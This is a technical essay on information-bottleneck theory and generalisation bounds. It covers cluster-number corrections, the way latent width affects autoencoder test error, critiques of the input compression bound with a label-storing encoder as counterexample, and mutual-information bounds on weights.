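For a table decoder, the harm from extra detail in T puts a definite limit on the size of T. *How many clusters?* (Still and Bialek, 2004) derives this limit for the original form of the bottleneck, in which T is the cluster an input belongs to. If the true distribution is known, more clusters always preserve more relevant information, so the method has no best number of clusters. In a sample, some of the apparent information is due to chance. Two clusters with the same true distribution of Y will have slightly different sampled distributions,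 and the difference counts as relevant information.

For n observations, K possible values of Y and N clusters with hard boundaries, Still and Bialek estimate that the sample overstates the relevant information by about

K N / (2n ln 2) bits.

This is essentially the decoder error of a table with K N entries. They subtract it and look for the number of clusters that maximizes the corrected information. Beyond that number, a new cluster adds fewer apparent bits than chance alone would supply.

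Their first test had 50 objects and 100 bins for Y. Each object's observations came from one of five normal distributions that differed only in variance. The uncorrected information rose with every added cluster. The corrected information peaked at five clusters when there were 200 or more observations per object, but at four when there were 100. With 100 observations, the correction subtracts 0.0144 bits per cluster, so the fifth cluster must have added less than that to the uncorrected information. With 5,000 observations per object, the correction falls to 0.0003 bits per cluster.

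A harder test used five normal distributions with the same variance and means only 0.2 standard deviations apart. The method still found all five, given 2,000 observations for each of 20 objects. When it failed, because the data were scarce and the distributions overlapped, it always reported too few clusters. On data spread around a ring, which have no true clusters, the best number of clusters grew roughly as n^(2/3) until the sample size n reached a few thousand, then levelled off at about 25. The best number measures how much detail the sample can support, whether or not the data have a true number of clusters.

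The same reasoning limits the trade-off parameter β when cluster membership is soft. The corrected curve peaks where 1/β equals 2^I(X;T)/(2n) times a factor between 1 and K. With 5,000 observations, K = 100 bins and 2 bits of input information, the largest useful β is therefore between 25 and 2,500, a range too wide to be much help in choosing it. The correction is also only the leading term of a series that Still and Bialek could not prove converges, although it was accurate in their simulations. It is based on the number of entries in a table, whereas a neural network's decoder shares its weights among all values of T, so there is no reason to expect the same formula to fit a neural network.

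### Relevant and residual bits in linear regression

Overfitting can also be measured in bits in a model's fitted weights. *Information bottleneck theory of high-dimensional regression* (Ngampruetikorn and Schwab, 2022) does this for a linear model with P weights and n training examples. Each target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise, and the true weights W come from a normal distribution. A learning algorithm turns the training set S into fitted weights Ŵ. The relevant bits are I(Ŵ;W), the information the fitted weights carry about the true ones. The residual bits are I(S;Ŵ|W), the remaining information they carry about the training set, which is noise.

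This is the bottleneck problem with the training set in place of the input and the true weights in place of the target. Residual bits play the role of surplus information, but they measure what the weights keep about chance details of the training set, rather than what T keeps about features of each input.

Because everything is Gaussian, the solution by Chechik and colleagues from the previous section gives the optimal frontier. The frontier is the fewest residual bits any algorithm needs to reach a given number of relevant bits, and reaching more relevant bits always requires more residual bits. Ordinary regression computes its weights deterministically from continuous data, so they contain infinitely many residual bits. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab therefore compared the frontier with a randomised ridge regression, which draws its weights from a normal distribution around the usual estimate.

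As n grows, the number of residual bits needed to extract a fixed share of the relevant information in the data rises in proportion to n, peaks near n = P and then falls. The formulas for the optimal algorithm explain this pattern, for example when the noise variance equals the signal variance and the target is 80% of the relevant information.

| Training examples | Relevant bits in the data | Residual bits needed for 80% of them |
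|---|---|---|
| n much smaller than P | 0.5 per example | 0.98 per example |
| n = 15P | 2 per weight | 0.57 per weight |
| n = 255P | 4 per weight | 0.29 per weight |

When there are few examples per weight, each one gives information about a different combination of weights, so the algorithm can't use the others to separate its signal from its noise, and each new example adds its own residual bits. When there are many examples per weight, their information overlaps, and the algorithm can average out the noise.

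The randomised regression follows the same pattern at a higher level. With almost no ridge penalty, it is close to the frontier when n is much smaller or much larger than P, and least efficient at n = P. A stronger penalty can bring it closer to the frontier. In the limit where the algorithm becomes deterministic, the leading inefficiency disappears at exactly the penalty that minimises prediction error, which suggests that the bits measure something relevant to test performance.

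If half of the input directions have large variance and half have small variance, the residual bits peak a second time at a larger n. The first peak comes from the large-variance directions, and the second appears when the sample is big enough to begin resolving the others. Test error curves can have matching shapes, called double and multiple descent. Ngampruetikorn and Schwab call their peaks an information-theoretic analogue of these and think the two may be connected, but they leave open how deep the connection goes.

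### Test error against bottleneck width

Whether an autoencoder with a wide latent overfits depends on what it has to reproduce. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (Rahimi, Refael and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear autoencoder never gets worse on clean test data as its bottleneck widens. The proof assumes that the training data, which may be noisy, vary in every direction. The best network with m latent dimensions then projects each input onto the m directions in which the training data vary most. A wider bottleneck adds directions without removing any, so the projection can only move closer to the input. The widths of the other layers matter only if one of them is narrower than the bottleneck.

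The result changes when the test inputs are noisy and the network has to recover the clean originals. Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections*, analysed a linear denoising autoencoder with d input dimensions, n training examples and a bottleneck of width k. They consider the case where d is larger than n and the clean data occupy only a few directions. Each extra latent dimension recovers part of the signal, which lowers the bias. It also lets through some of the test noise, which raises the variance by an amount proportional to

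c/(c − 1), where c = d/n.

That factor is 11 when d is 1.1 times n, 2 when d is twice n, and 1.1 when d is ten times n. For a direction of moderate strength, where the training signal equals the training noise in the paper's formula, an extra latent dimension helps at d = 1.1n only if the mean squared test signal along that direction is more than 7.3 times the noise variance of a single input. At d = 2n, the threshold falls to 1.3 times. The best width therefore depends on the number of examples, and experiments on CIFAR-10 photographs were consistent with this.

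Ham and colleagues also found that the test error still peaks near d = n when the bottleneck is too narrow for the network to fit its training data exactly. The usual explanation of double descent places the peak at the point of exact fit, which such a network never reaches. So limiting the width of T lowers the variance but does not remove the peak. Adding the noisy input to the network's output through a skip connection, so that the network only has to predict the noise, flattens the peak considerably.

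The evidence for nonlinear networks is mostly experimental. *Does Double Descent Occur in Self-Supervised Learning?* (2023) varied the latent width and the hidden width of autoencoders separately, on artificial data with 20 hidden variables, and found no double descent in the test loss for either. Rahimi and colleagues used a similar data model, with 20 hidden variables and 50 observed features. They varied the share of noisy training examples and the strength of the noise, and tested on clean data. When 90% of the examples had noise with about 32 times the energy of the signal, the test loss fell, rose and fell again as either the hidden layers or the latent layer grew. There was no second descent when signal and noise had equal energy, or when at most a fifth of the examples were noisy. The difference in noise probably explains why the earlier study found no double descent.

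In their account, a network of intermediate size has just enough capacity to reproduce the noise, while a larger one can reproduce the noise and still learn the signal. They compared convolutional networks with 3, 5 and 60 channels on handwritten digits, with heavy noise added to half of the training images. The 5-channel network reconstructed noisy images worst and the 60-channel network best, although none had been trained to remove noise. For some network sizes, training on 10,000 examples gave a higher test loss than training on 5,000, because the larger sample had moved the peak in test loss. With single-cell gene-expression data, the test loss sometimes fell a third time and sometimes rose again at the largest sizes, so enlarging a network past the peak does not always improve it.

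Most of these curves vary the width of the hidden layers while the latent dimension stays fixed, at 25, 30 or 45 for the 50-feature data, so they are evidence more about the capacity of the encoder and decoder than about T. Once the latent and hidden layers were both wider than the input, the test loss dropped to zero because the network had learned to copy its input. Rahimi and colleagues reasonably left this case out of their main analysis, but it is an exception to the rule that large latents overfit when reconstruction error is the only measure.

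### When wide latents stay harmless

The claim that small latents underfit is close to a theorem if "small" refers to bits. If it refers to dimensions, the claim is a good guide when the networks are smooth and modest in size. A latent that is just large enough in principle can still do badly because it is hard to train, as the pendulum experiments showed. Large latents overfit only when the extra dimensions carry surplus information, the decoder is flexible enough to exploit it, and the sample is small or noisy enough for its chance patterns to matter.

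The extra dimensions often collapse, as in the variational autoencoders of the previous section. *GOLD* (2026), a system that designs RNA sequences to fit a given structure, uses a variational autoencoder. When its developers raised the latent dimension to 64 as a stress test, the surplus dimensions carried no information, and the model that generates new latents treated them as noise.

Surplus dimensions can also repeat what T already contains. In the LeJEPA experiments, an encoder trained on a spiral with two hidden variables filled its surplus dimensions with nonlinear functions of the same two. The representation spread over about four directions, but the extra ones gave a decoder no information that it could not have computed from the first two. On another data set, with eight hidden variables, the surplus dimensions collapsed instead. Recovery stayed near 99% with up to 16 dimensions,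 though some runs with 32 or 64 lost one of the variables.

Problems are easier to find when a model is trained on few examples or pushed to use every dimension. *One latent to fit them all* (2025) compressed the effect of gas and galaxies on the distribution of matter in four suites of cosmological simulations. Two latent dimensions were enough. Models with a third dimension failed in three ways. The paper interprets two of these as signs of overfitting, including a latent distribution that was far too concentrated. In the other, the third dimension was either meaningless or a near copy of one of the others, a redundancy that need not hurt predictions.

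We cannot yet predict from theory which of these will happen. According to Das, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes*, most existing theory of autoencoders covers either nonlinear networks without a bottleneck or bottlenecks without expressive nonlinear networks. They analyse the two together, for a one-dimensional bottleneck with a shallow encoder and decoder. They prove that, with the bottleneck fixed, the loss of a wide but finite network stays close to that of an infinitely wide one, over a limited stretch of training and at the optimum. The proof does not cover how test error changes with the width of the bottleneck. For deep nonlinear networks, the only way to find that out at present is to train networks with several bottleneck widths and measure their loss on held-out data.

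## The argument that compressing inputs guarantees generalisation

The lookup table and the one-number memoriser overfit because of what their decoders store, however few bits T carries. There are two well-known arguments that a small I(X;T) keeps the generalisation gap small. Both contain sound steps, but for ordinary neural networks both fail at steps we can identify. The first, from 2010, concerns how accurately we can estimate relevant information from a finite sample. The second, which Tishby presented in lectures in 2017, counts the classifiers that a decoder could build on a compressed input.

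### Estimating relevant information from a sample

The 1999 method assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known. In practice, researchers use the frequencies in a sample, which gives only an estimate Î(T;Y) of I(T;Y). In *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (2010), Shamir, Sabato and Tishby asked how far this estimate can be from the true value.

Their simplest theorem is for an encoder that someone fixes before drawing the sample. If T has K possible values, then with probability 1 − δ the error is at most

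(3K + 2) ln n √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2n) nats,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n. The number of possible inputs does not appear, and could even be infinite, because the sample only has to show how often each of the K values occurs with each label. The bound is loose. For a binary T and Y, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.57 nats, while the entropy of a binary target is at most 0.69 nats. A million examples bring it down to 0.16.

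If the same sample is also used to choose the encoder, the guarantee has to cover every possible encoder. In the theorem for this case, the error bound grows with √(K|X|), where |X| is the number of possible inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible values, so no realistic sample is large enough to make the bound useful for images.

A further theorem, which also covers all encoders at once, brings in compression. Up to a factor that depends on δ and the number of classes, its leading term is

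C₁ ln n √(K I(X;T)) / √n,

where C₁ depends only on the distribution of X. Shamir and colleagues take this as a reason to penalise I(X;T), in the way that other learning methods penalise complex models.

These theorems concern the estimate of I(T;Y), but a user cares about classification errors. Shamir and colleagues connect the two using document classification, where a classifier pools many words from the same document. If the classes are evenly spread and T keeps a fraction α of the relevant information, then documents 1/α times as long give a similar bound on the error rate. This is a rough guide even in a simple case. For the noisy copy of the flipped bit, it suggests that 1.66 times as many observations are needed, but the Chernoff exponents gave almost twice as many.

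### Why the best compression seemed to be intermediate

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied these results to the layers of neural networks. They start from a bound in which the error in the estimate of I(T;Y) is of order K|Y|/√n, where K is the number of values T can take and |Y| is the number of classes. They then replace K with an "effective" number of values, 2^I(X;T). The sample estimate of relevant information rises as T keeps more bits, but the possible error doubles with each bit. Subtracting the possible error from the estimate gives a worst-case curve that rises to a peak and then falls.

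Suppose there are ten equally likely classes, the label is a function of the input, and n is 50,000. If we set the unstated constant in the bound to 1, the possible error is 0.045 × 2^I(X;T) bits. A T that contains just the label has 3.32 bits of relevant information in the sample, of which the bound guarantees 2.87. Each further bit about the input doubles the possible error without adding to the estimate, so at 6.2 bits of input information the guarantee is zero. Tishby and Zaslavsky conclude: "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

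The bound is an upper limit on the error, so the error may be small even when the bound is large. At best, the bound could show that compression is sufficient for generalisation, not that it is necessary.

Which bound applies also depends on whether T is chosen before or after seeing the sample. The 2010 theorem without |X| applies to an encoder fixed in advance, whereas a network learns its layers from the sample. For learned layers, Shamir and colleagues have only the theorem with |X| and the one with C₁.

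The constant C₁ causes trouble of its own. In the proof it is proportional to 1/p_min, where p_min is the probability of the rarest input, and it is therefore at least proportional to |X|. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, worked out what this means for the sample size. Ignoring logarithms of n, an error below ε requires at least

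I(X;T) log(1/δ) / (p_min² ε²)

examples. With only 1,024 equally likely inputs, the factor 1/p_min² is already more than a million, so each input would appear over a thousand times in the sample, even before the requirement on ε. Someone with that much data could learn the right answer for every input separately and would have no need of compression. A review of self-supervised learning, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), likewise restates the 2010 result as an error proportional to |X| log n / √n.

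Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues doubt that a better proof could remove this dependence entirely. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, nothing can be guaranteed for inputs outside the training set without assumptions about the data. Since the 2010 theorem restricts neither the labels nor the encoder, it can only work if almost no input is left unseen.

### The input compression bound

The other argument is about the generalisation gap itself. It starts from a standard result about a learner that chooses from a finite set of functions. For a single function, fixed in advance, the chance that its training error is lower than its expected error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With |H| functions to choose from, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting that equal to δ gives, with probability 1 − δ,

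gap ≤ √[(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

If a binary classifier may give any label to any input, there are 2^|X| functions, and the bound is useless unless n is larger than the number of possible inputs. The argument reduces this count in two steps. First, although |X| may be huge, almost all the probability lies on about 2^H(X) "typical" inputs, each with a probability of about 2^−H(X). Second, T merges these inputs into clusters of about 2^H(X|T) each, which leaves 2^H(X) / 2^H(X|T) = 2^I(X;T) clusters. A decoder that sees only T has to give every input in a cluster the same label, so it can represent about 2^(2^I(X;T)) functions. Taking the logarithm and dropping a factor of 0.69 gives the input compression bound:

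gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;T) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is 0.7% when T carries 1 bit and 10% when it carries 10 bits. At 14.6 bits it reaches 50%, which is uninformative for a balanced binary task. Because the formula depends on 2^I(X;T) divided by n, removing one bit from T helps as much as doubling the training set. That would be a large benefit from compression, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* still repeats the claim that the benefit is exponential.

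### Rare inputs and the typical set

The count of typical inputs comes from Shannon's theory of long messages. If a message consists of many independent symbols, the logarithm of its probability, divided by its length, settles near a fixed value. Nearly all messages that occur then have about the same probability. The argument treats an image as such a message, with its patches as the symbols.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues object that this result holds in the limit of infinite length, where H(X) becomes infinite too. A useful bound needs an entropy below about log₂ n, which is at most 30 bits for almost any data set. Their example of a very long message with low entropy has 2^30 binary digits, each of which is 1 with probability 2^−30, so there is one 1 on average. Its entropy is 31.4 bits, so the argument gives about 2^31.4 typical messages. But the message with no 1s has a probability of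 0.37, and the probability of two or more 1s is 0.26. There are about 2^59 messages with exactly two 1s, so the estimate leaves out most of the messages that a learner could encounter.

A correct count has to allow for inputs much rarer than average. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p(x)), and a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/ε times its average with probability at most ε. So all but a share ε of the probability lies on inputs with p(x) of at least 2^(−H(X)/ε), and there can be at most 2^(H(X)/ε) of these. The entropy in the exponent is now divided by the accuracy we want. From this, Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that the gap stays below ε, with probability 1 − δ, if

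n ≥ [2^(6H(X)/ε) + log(1/δ)] / ε².

The theorem also applies to a representation T in place of X, provided the encoder does not depend on the training data. For a deterministic encoder, H(T) equals I(X;T). Assuming that the input has many independent parts hardly improves the count. At ε = 0.01, the assumption lowers the total probability of rare inputs from 0.01 to 0.00995.

The division by ε comes from the problem itself and not only from the proof, as a heavy-tailed example from Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues shows. One input has probability 0.99, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over M rare inputs. The entropy is h(0.01) + 0.01 log₂ M, where h(0.01) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.01. An entropy of 1 bit therefore allows M to be about 2^92, whereas the formula based on typical inputs would give only two inputs. (Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues give 2^94, apparently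 because they computed h(0.01) in nats.)

We can check how this affects the input compression bound by setting T equal to X, which fixes the encoder, and drawing the labels of the rare inputs by coin flips. A decoder that memorises its training examples makes no training errors. On new data it has to guess on rare inputs, because almost none of them were in its training set, which gives an error rate and a generalisation gap of 0.5%. With 50,000 examples the bound allows a gap of 0.7%, so it holds. With a million examples the bound tightens to 0.16%, but the gap is still 0.5%, because the sample contains only about 10,000 of the 2^92 rare inputs.

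H(X) bits are enough to describe X only on average. A guarantee about errors depends on bounding the total probability of inputs with long descriptions, and there can be many such inputs even when the average description is short. Some distributions cannot be learned to within an error of ε from fewer than 2^((H(X)−1)/ε) examples. For 2 bits of entropy and an error of 1%, that is 2^100 examples.

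This flaw matters less when the values of T are about equally common, because the original count is then nearly right. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues add that a loose bound can still help compare two problems that differ only in their entropy.

### An encoder that stores the labels

A more serious problem is that the input compression bound counts only the decoders, which are the ways to label a fixed set of clusters. A neural network learns both the clusters and their labels from the same training set, so the bound doesn't account for the choice of clusters.

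Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues construct an encoder that exploits this. Suppose the task is binary and balanced, every input has one correct label, and inputs practically never repeat, as in sorting photographs into cats and dogs. For each photograph in the training set, the encoder outputs the correct label, 0 or 1. For any other photograph, it outputs an arbitrary bit unrelated to the label. The decoder outputs the bit it receives.

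This network makes no training errors and is right half the time on new photographs, so its gap is 50%. T is a single binary digit, so I(X;T) is at most 1 bit, and with 50,000 examples the input compression bound limits the gap to 0.7%. The real gap is about 70 times as large. More data increase the discrepancy, because the limit shrinks as n grows but the gap does not.

The estimation argument fails on the same example. In the training set, T equals the label, so T is optimal for a bottleneck method with any β above 1, but on new data I(T;Y) is zero. The 2010 theorem with C₁ is still true, but only because C₁ is so large for photographs that the theorem allows an error of a full bit.

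The one-number code that memorises a training set needed 15.6 bits, so a strict enough limit on I(X;T) would have ruled it out. In this example, the memorised information is in the encoder's weights instead of the decoder's, and the code needs only 1 bit.

The argument fails when the learner chooses the encoder as well as the decoder. With two clusters and a fixed encoder, there are only four possible decoders. But if the learner also chooses the encoder, there are still 2^|X| ways to assign inputs to the two clusters, which is the number of functions the argument set out to reduce.

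Gradient descent may well avoid such encoders in many networks, but the guarantee then has to come from the training algorithm. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, accept the counterexample and call the original proof incomplete even for fixed encoders. They supply a proof for encoders that do not depend on the training set, such as a network pre-trained on other data with its last layers retrained. They also prove another bound that adds a term for what the encoder learned from the training set.

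### A test on infinitely wide networks

The input compression bound could still describe the networks people train. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022) tested it on thousands of models in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, choosing a type of network for which they could calculate I(X;T) with some confidence.

In the limit of infinite width, the outputs for a given input across networks trained from different random starting weights follow a normal distribution with a known mean and variance. This gives p(t|x) for the output T without added noise or binning. From these distributions, Galloway and colleagues computed a lower and an upper estimate of I(X;T) on the training set and used the upper one. The lower estimate cannot exceed ln n nats, for the same reason as the InfoNCE estimates in the experiments on latent dimension, so they discarded models whose upper estimate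 was above that level. Discarding them did not make the bound look more accurate, because at ln n nats it already allows a gap of about 71%, which no model that does at least as well as guessing would exceed.

All the tasks were binary, such as telling one digit from another. One experiment sampled 900 models for each of five image datasets, with random depth, regularisation strength, activation function and number of training examples (250 to 2,000), and checked each model at five points in training. The other used all 45 pairs of classes in each dataset, with 1,000 or 2,000 examples, and checked 4,500 models at the end of training. Both experiments set δ to 0.05, so the gap should have been within the bound at least 95% of the time.

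| Images | Within the bound, during training | Within the bound, at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 100% | 100% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 59.3% | 68.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 44.5% | 27.0% |

The two sets with perfect scores were easy, with average gaps of about 1% at the end of training. On the two hardest sets, the bound failed far more often than its confidence level allows, so it is not a valid guarantee even for these models.

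Galloway and colleagues point out that the bound held much more often for accurate models. Among SVHN models with a test accuracy of at least 80%, 94% were within the bound, as were 96% of CIFAR-10 models with at least 87%. I don't think this is strong evidence for the bound, because a model with 87% test accuracy cannot have a gap above 13 points, whatever its I(X;T). A generalisation bound is also meant for cases where no test set is available. Selecting models by training accuracy avoids both problems, but it gave mixed results. In the first experiment, all the models with no training errors were within the bound on four of the five datasets, though there were only 20 such models for SVHN. On the fifth, CIFAR-10, 72.6% of them were within it.

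For some of the best models the bound was tight. One CIFAR-10 model, trained on 1,966 examples, had a gap of 5.6% and a bound of 7.6%. A EuroSAT model with no gap had a bound of 22.6%, which is loose but still below 50%. These results are notable for so few examples, because many bounds for neural networks are too large to rule anything out.

### What happens with random labels

Galloway and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 1,000 EuroSAT images with the real labels and again with random ones. Training on random labels is the closest case in this setting to the encoder that stores labels. With random labels, no model can do better than 50% on new examples, so any success on the training set is memorisation.

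| Regularisation | Labels | Training accuracy | Gap | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | real | 97.9% | −0.8% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | random | 71.3% | 21.3% | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | real | 99.5% | 0.9% | 60.2% |
| 0.01 | random | 89.7% | 39.7% | 38.5% |

They describe the bound as a good approximation of the gap for random labels, and the numbers are close. But in both cases the bound is smaller than the gap, which an upper bound should not be. They also caution that the bound need not hold in this test, because the training and test labels come from different distributions. That explanation does not seem sufficient to me, because if the test labels had been random too, the accuracy on them would still have been 50% and the gap the same.

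At equal regularisation, the bound also ranks the models in the wrong order. The model with real labels generalises almost perfectly, yet it has the higher I(X;T) and so the higher bound. Galloway and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires equal training accuracy, since fitting more examples takes more information. With regularisation of 0.001, both models fitted their training sets perfectly and the order was correct, with the lower estimate of I(X;T) at 5.78 nats for real labels and 6.37 for random ones. The upper estimates both exceeded ln n, so the method gives no usable bound at this setting.

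The comparison did have a practical use. On the binary tasks where the bound failed most often, networks began to fit real labels better than random ones at a lower value of the bound. Across the nine EuroSAT tasks, this value had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the share of models within the bound, so someone without a test set could treat a low value as a warning that the bound may fail.

### How much a correlation can show

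One counterexample refutes a guarantee, and no correlation can restore it. A correlation can show that, among models trained in a certain way, those with lower I(X;T) tend to have smaller gaps. Even this correlation was fairly weak in the infinite-width experiments. Among models with no training errors, the rank correlation between the bound and the gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.39, depending on the images. In the second experiment, training accuracy alone usually ranked the gaps better than the bound did. Galloway and colleagues reply that a bound need not rank models well, since gaps of 1% and 29% are both consistent with a limit of 30%. This is true, but then a good ranking would not be strong evidence for the bound either.

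Lower I(X;T) and a smaller generalisation gap may also have a common cause. In one EuroSAT example, raising the regularisation from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the bound from 50% to 15% and the gap on noisy test images from 38% to 10%. Regularisation limits how sharply the outputs can vary between similar inputs, which reduces I(X;T) and probably also makes the model less sensitive to noise. The experiment does not show whether the lower I(X;T) contributed to the smaller gap.

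The test is milder than it looks because of the models it uses. Infinitely wide networks of this kind are equivalent to kernel regression, in which the features are fixed before training and the labels determine only how the model combines them. They have much less freedom than an ordinary network to build an encoder around the training labels, so they come closer to meeting the premise that the counterexample violates. Galloway and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to networks of finite width.

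Kawaguchi and colleagues measured 540 networks of finite width trained on CIFAR-10. The average of I(X;T) over five layers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the gap between training and test loss, but a linear correlation of only 0.21, so it predicted the order of the gaps far better than their size. The networks were deterministic, and the researchers added noise in the analysis to estimate I(X;T), so both correlations depend partly on how they set that noise.

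In another experiment they tried to hold compression fixed. They trained 216 small networks on a five-class task with two-dimensional inputs and constrained the estimate of I(X;T) to stay near one value, about half of what it reached without the constraint. The networks still differed in how well they generalised. A second estimate of I(X;T), which the constraint did not hold fixed, had a linear correlation of 0.37 with the generalisation gap, so most of the variation in the gap came from something else.

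## Bounds that also count what the model learned from the training set

An encoder that stores the training labels can satisfy any useful limit on I(X;T), because what it memorised is in its weights. Input compression limits the bits that T keeps about each input, while model compression limits the bits that the learned weights W keep about the training set S, measured by the mutual information I(S;W). Either can occur without the other. An encoder fixed before any data is collected has no information about the training set, even if T is an exact copy of X.

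### The bound from I(S;W)

In 2017 Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved that, on average over training sets,

gap ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n),

with the information in nats. The number σ² is the variance proxy of the loss: the loss of any fixed model must have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance σ². Any loss between 0 and 1 has a variance proxy of at most 1/4, so for error rates the bound is √(I(S;W)/(2n)).

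The proof compares a model paired with its own training set with the same model paired with an unrelated set of n examples. In the second case the examples are new to the model, so the gap is zero on average. The divergence between the two joint distributions is I(S;W), by the definition of mutual information. A general inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, limits how far an average can move when the distribution changes. Here it gives, for any positive λ,

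λ × gap ≤ I(S;W) + λ²σ²/(2n).

The last term is small because an average of n independent losses has a variance proxy of σ²/n. Dividing by λ and choosing the best λ gives the bound.

If the learner chooses among |H| functions, I(S;W) is at most ln|H|, so the result includes the leading term of the older bound that counts functions. The new bound can be much tighter because functions that the learner never picks add nothing to I(S;W).

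The bound handles the label-storing encoder correctly. That network has a gap of 50% with 50,000 examples, so I(S;W) must be at least 25,000 nats, or about 36,000 bits. For the bound to guarantee a gap of at most 10%, I(S;W) must be at most 1,000 nats, or 1,443 bits. A million 32-bit weights can store 32 million bits, so the training algorithm would have to use almost none of that capacity for information about the training set.

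### Infinite values and the conditional form

Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner puts a threshold halfway between the highest training input labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1. The threshold is an exact function of continuous data, so I(S;W) is infinite, although such thresholds generalise very well.

In 2020 Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou introduced a bound that is always finite. They imagine a pool of 2n examples in n pairs, with a coin flip deciding which member of each pair goes into the training set. Their bound depends on how much information the trained model gives about the coin flips to someone who knows the whole pool, which is at most n bits. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove a version that counts only the information in the predicted labels of the pooled examples. If these labels give R nats of information about the coin flips, the average gap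 between training and test error rates is at most √(2R/n). For example, with 50,000 training examples, a classifier that applies a threshold to a single number can label the 100,000 pooled inputs in only 100,001 ways, so R is at most about 11.5 nats and the gap is at most about 2.1 percentage points.

Steinke and Zakynthinou's form of the bound is still far too pessimistic for some learners. One example is a learner that predicts new numbers using the average of n training numbers between 0 and 1, with squared error as the loss. Its gap is twice the variance of the numbers divided by n. But two different selections from the pool practically never have the same average, so every coin flip can be recovered from the average. This makes the bound √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1.

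Rounding the average to three decimal places fixes this. The average then has at most 1,001 possible values, so I(S;W) is at most 6.9 nats and the 2017 bound gives 0.8%. Rounding changes each loss by at most 0.001, which adds 0.2 percentage points to the guarantee for the exact average. In *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025) recommend this kind of lossy version as the remedy for the failures of bounds like Xu and Raginsky's, citing two 2023 papers on those failures, by Haghifam and colleagues and by Livni.

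### A proof that passes from T to the weights

A limit on I(X;T) does not necessarily limit I(S;W), but *Information-Theoretic Limits of Integrated Sensing and Communication with Finite Learning Capacity* (Rostami Ghadi, López-Martínez and colleagues, 2025) assumes that it does. The paper studies radio systems that use one signal both to carry data and to sense the surroundings, as radar does. A learned module holds a representation T of the transmitted signal X, and the paper caps I(X;T) at a fixed value. One theorem relates the system's data rate and sensing error to the module's generalisation error.

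Their proof starts from the 2017 bound, written without σ², and then has to connect I(S;W) to the budget. They argue that the training data, the input and the representation form a Markov chain S–X–T, so by the data-processing inequality I(S;W) "scales proportionally" with I(X;T). But the inequality gives no limit on I(S;W), because W is not in the chain. It would give only I(S;T) ≤ I(X;T), which is an upper limit and not a proportionality. The chain also doesn't hold for a learned encoder, because T depends on the weights as well as on X, and the weights depend on S. The label-storing encoder contradicts the conclusion, since its I(X;T) is at most 1 bit and its I(S;W) is at least 36,000 bits.

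The paper's formulas for how the budget limits data rate and sensing accuracy treat the encoder as given, so they do not need this step. The theorem on generalisation error needs it and remains unproved.

### The theorems of 2023

The first theorem that Kawaguchi and colleagues proved covers encoders that do not depend on the training set. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ G₃ √[(I(X;T|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n] + G₁/√n.

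The factors G₁, G₂ and G₃ grow at most logarithmically with n when everything else is fixed. The surplus information I(X;T|Y) replaces I(X;T), so a representation can in principle lower the bound without losing any relevant information. The bound contains the surplus information itself, while the older input compression bound contains 2^I(X;T). With 50,000 examples and 10 surplus bits, the main term is 1.2% if we set G₃ to 1 and G₂ to 0. At 20 bits it is 1.7%, whereas the input compression bound is far above 100%.

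For an encoder E that learns from S, the second theorem adds the information that the encoder keeps about the training set:

gap ≤ G₃ √[((I(X;T|Y) + I(E;S)) ln 2 + G₂) / n] + G₁/√n,

where G₁ now also grows with the square root of I(E;S). The theorem holds for all layers at once, so we can use whichever layer gives the smallest value. At the input, the encoder does nothing, so I(E;S) is zero and the surplus information is at its highest. Deeper layers have less surplus information but a larger I(E;S). At the output, the whole network is the encoder, and the bound depends on model compression alone. The label-storing encoder is no longer a counterexample, because its I(E;S) is enormous.

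The proof of the first theorem divides the values of T into a typical set and the rest. A new input falls outside the typical set with a probability of order 1/√n, so such inputs add little to the gap. For inputs inside the set, the gap depends on how far the sample frequencies are from the true probabilities. A result on multinomial distributions limits this difference to about √(ln M / n), where M is the number of typical values. M is at most 2^(I(X;T|Y) + C) for some constant C, so ln M grows at most linearly with the surplus information I(X;T|Y).

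For the second theorem, Kawaguchi and colleagues construct a set of at most 2^(I(E;S) + C′) encoders that very probably contains the one that training produces. Each member is a fixed encoder, so the first theorem applies to it. To make the guarantee hold for all members at once, they divide δ by the size of the set. The bound contains ln(1/δ), so this adds a term I(E;S) ln 2 to it.

### Finite alphabets and hidden factors

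Both proofs assume a finite number of possible inputs and encoders, as on a digital computer, which keeps the mutual information finite. For continuous inputs, Kawaguchi and colleagues round T. If rounding changes the loss on any example by at most C, the original network's gap is at most the bound for the rounded network plus 2C. Coarser rounding lowers the mutual information but raises C, so it does not necessarily improve the guarantee.

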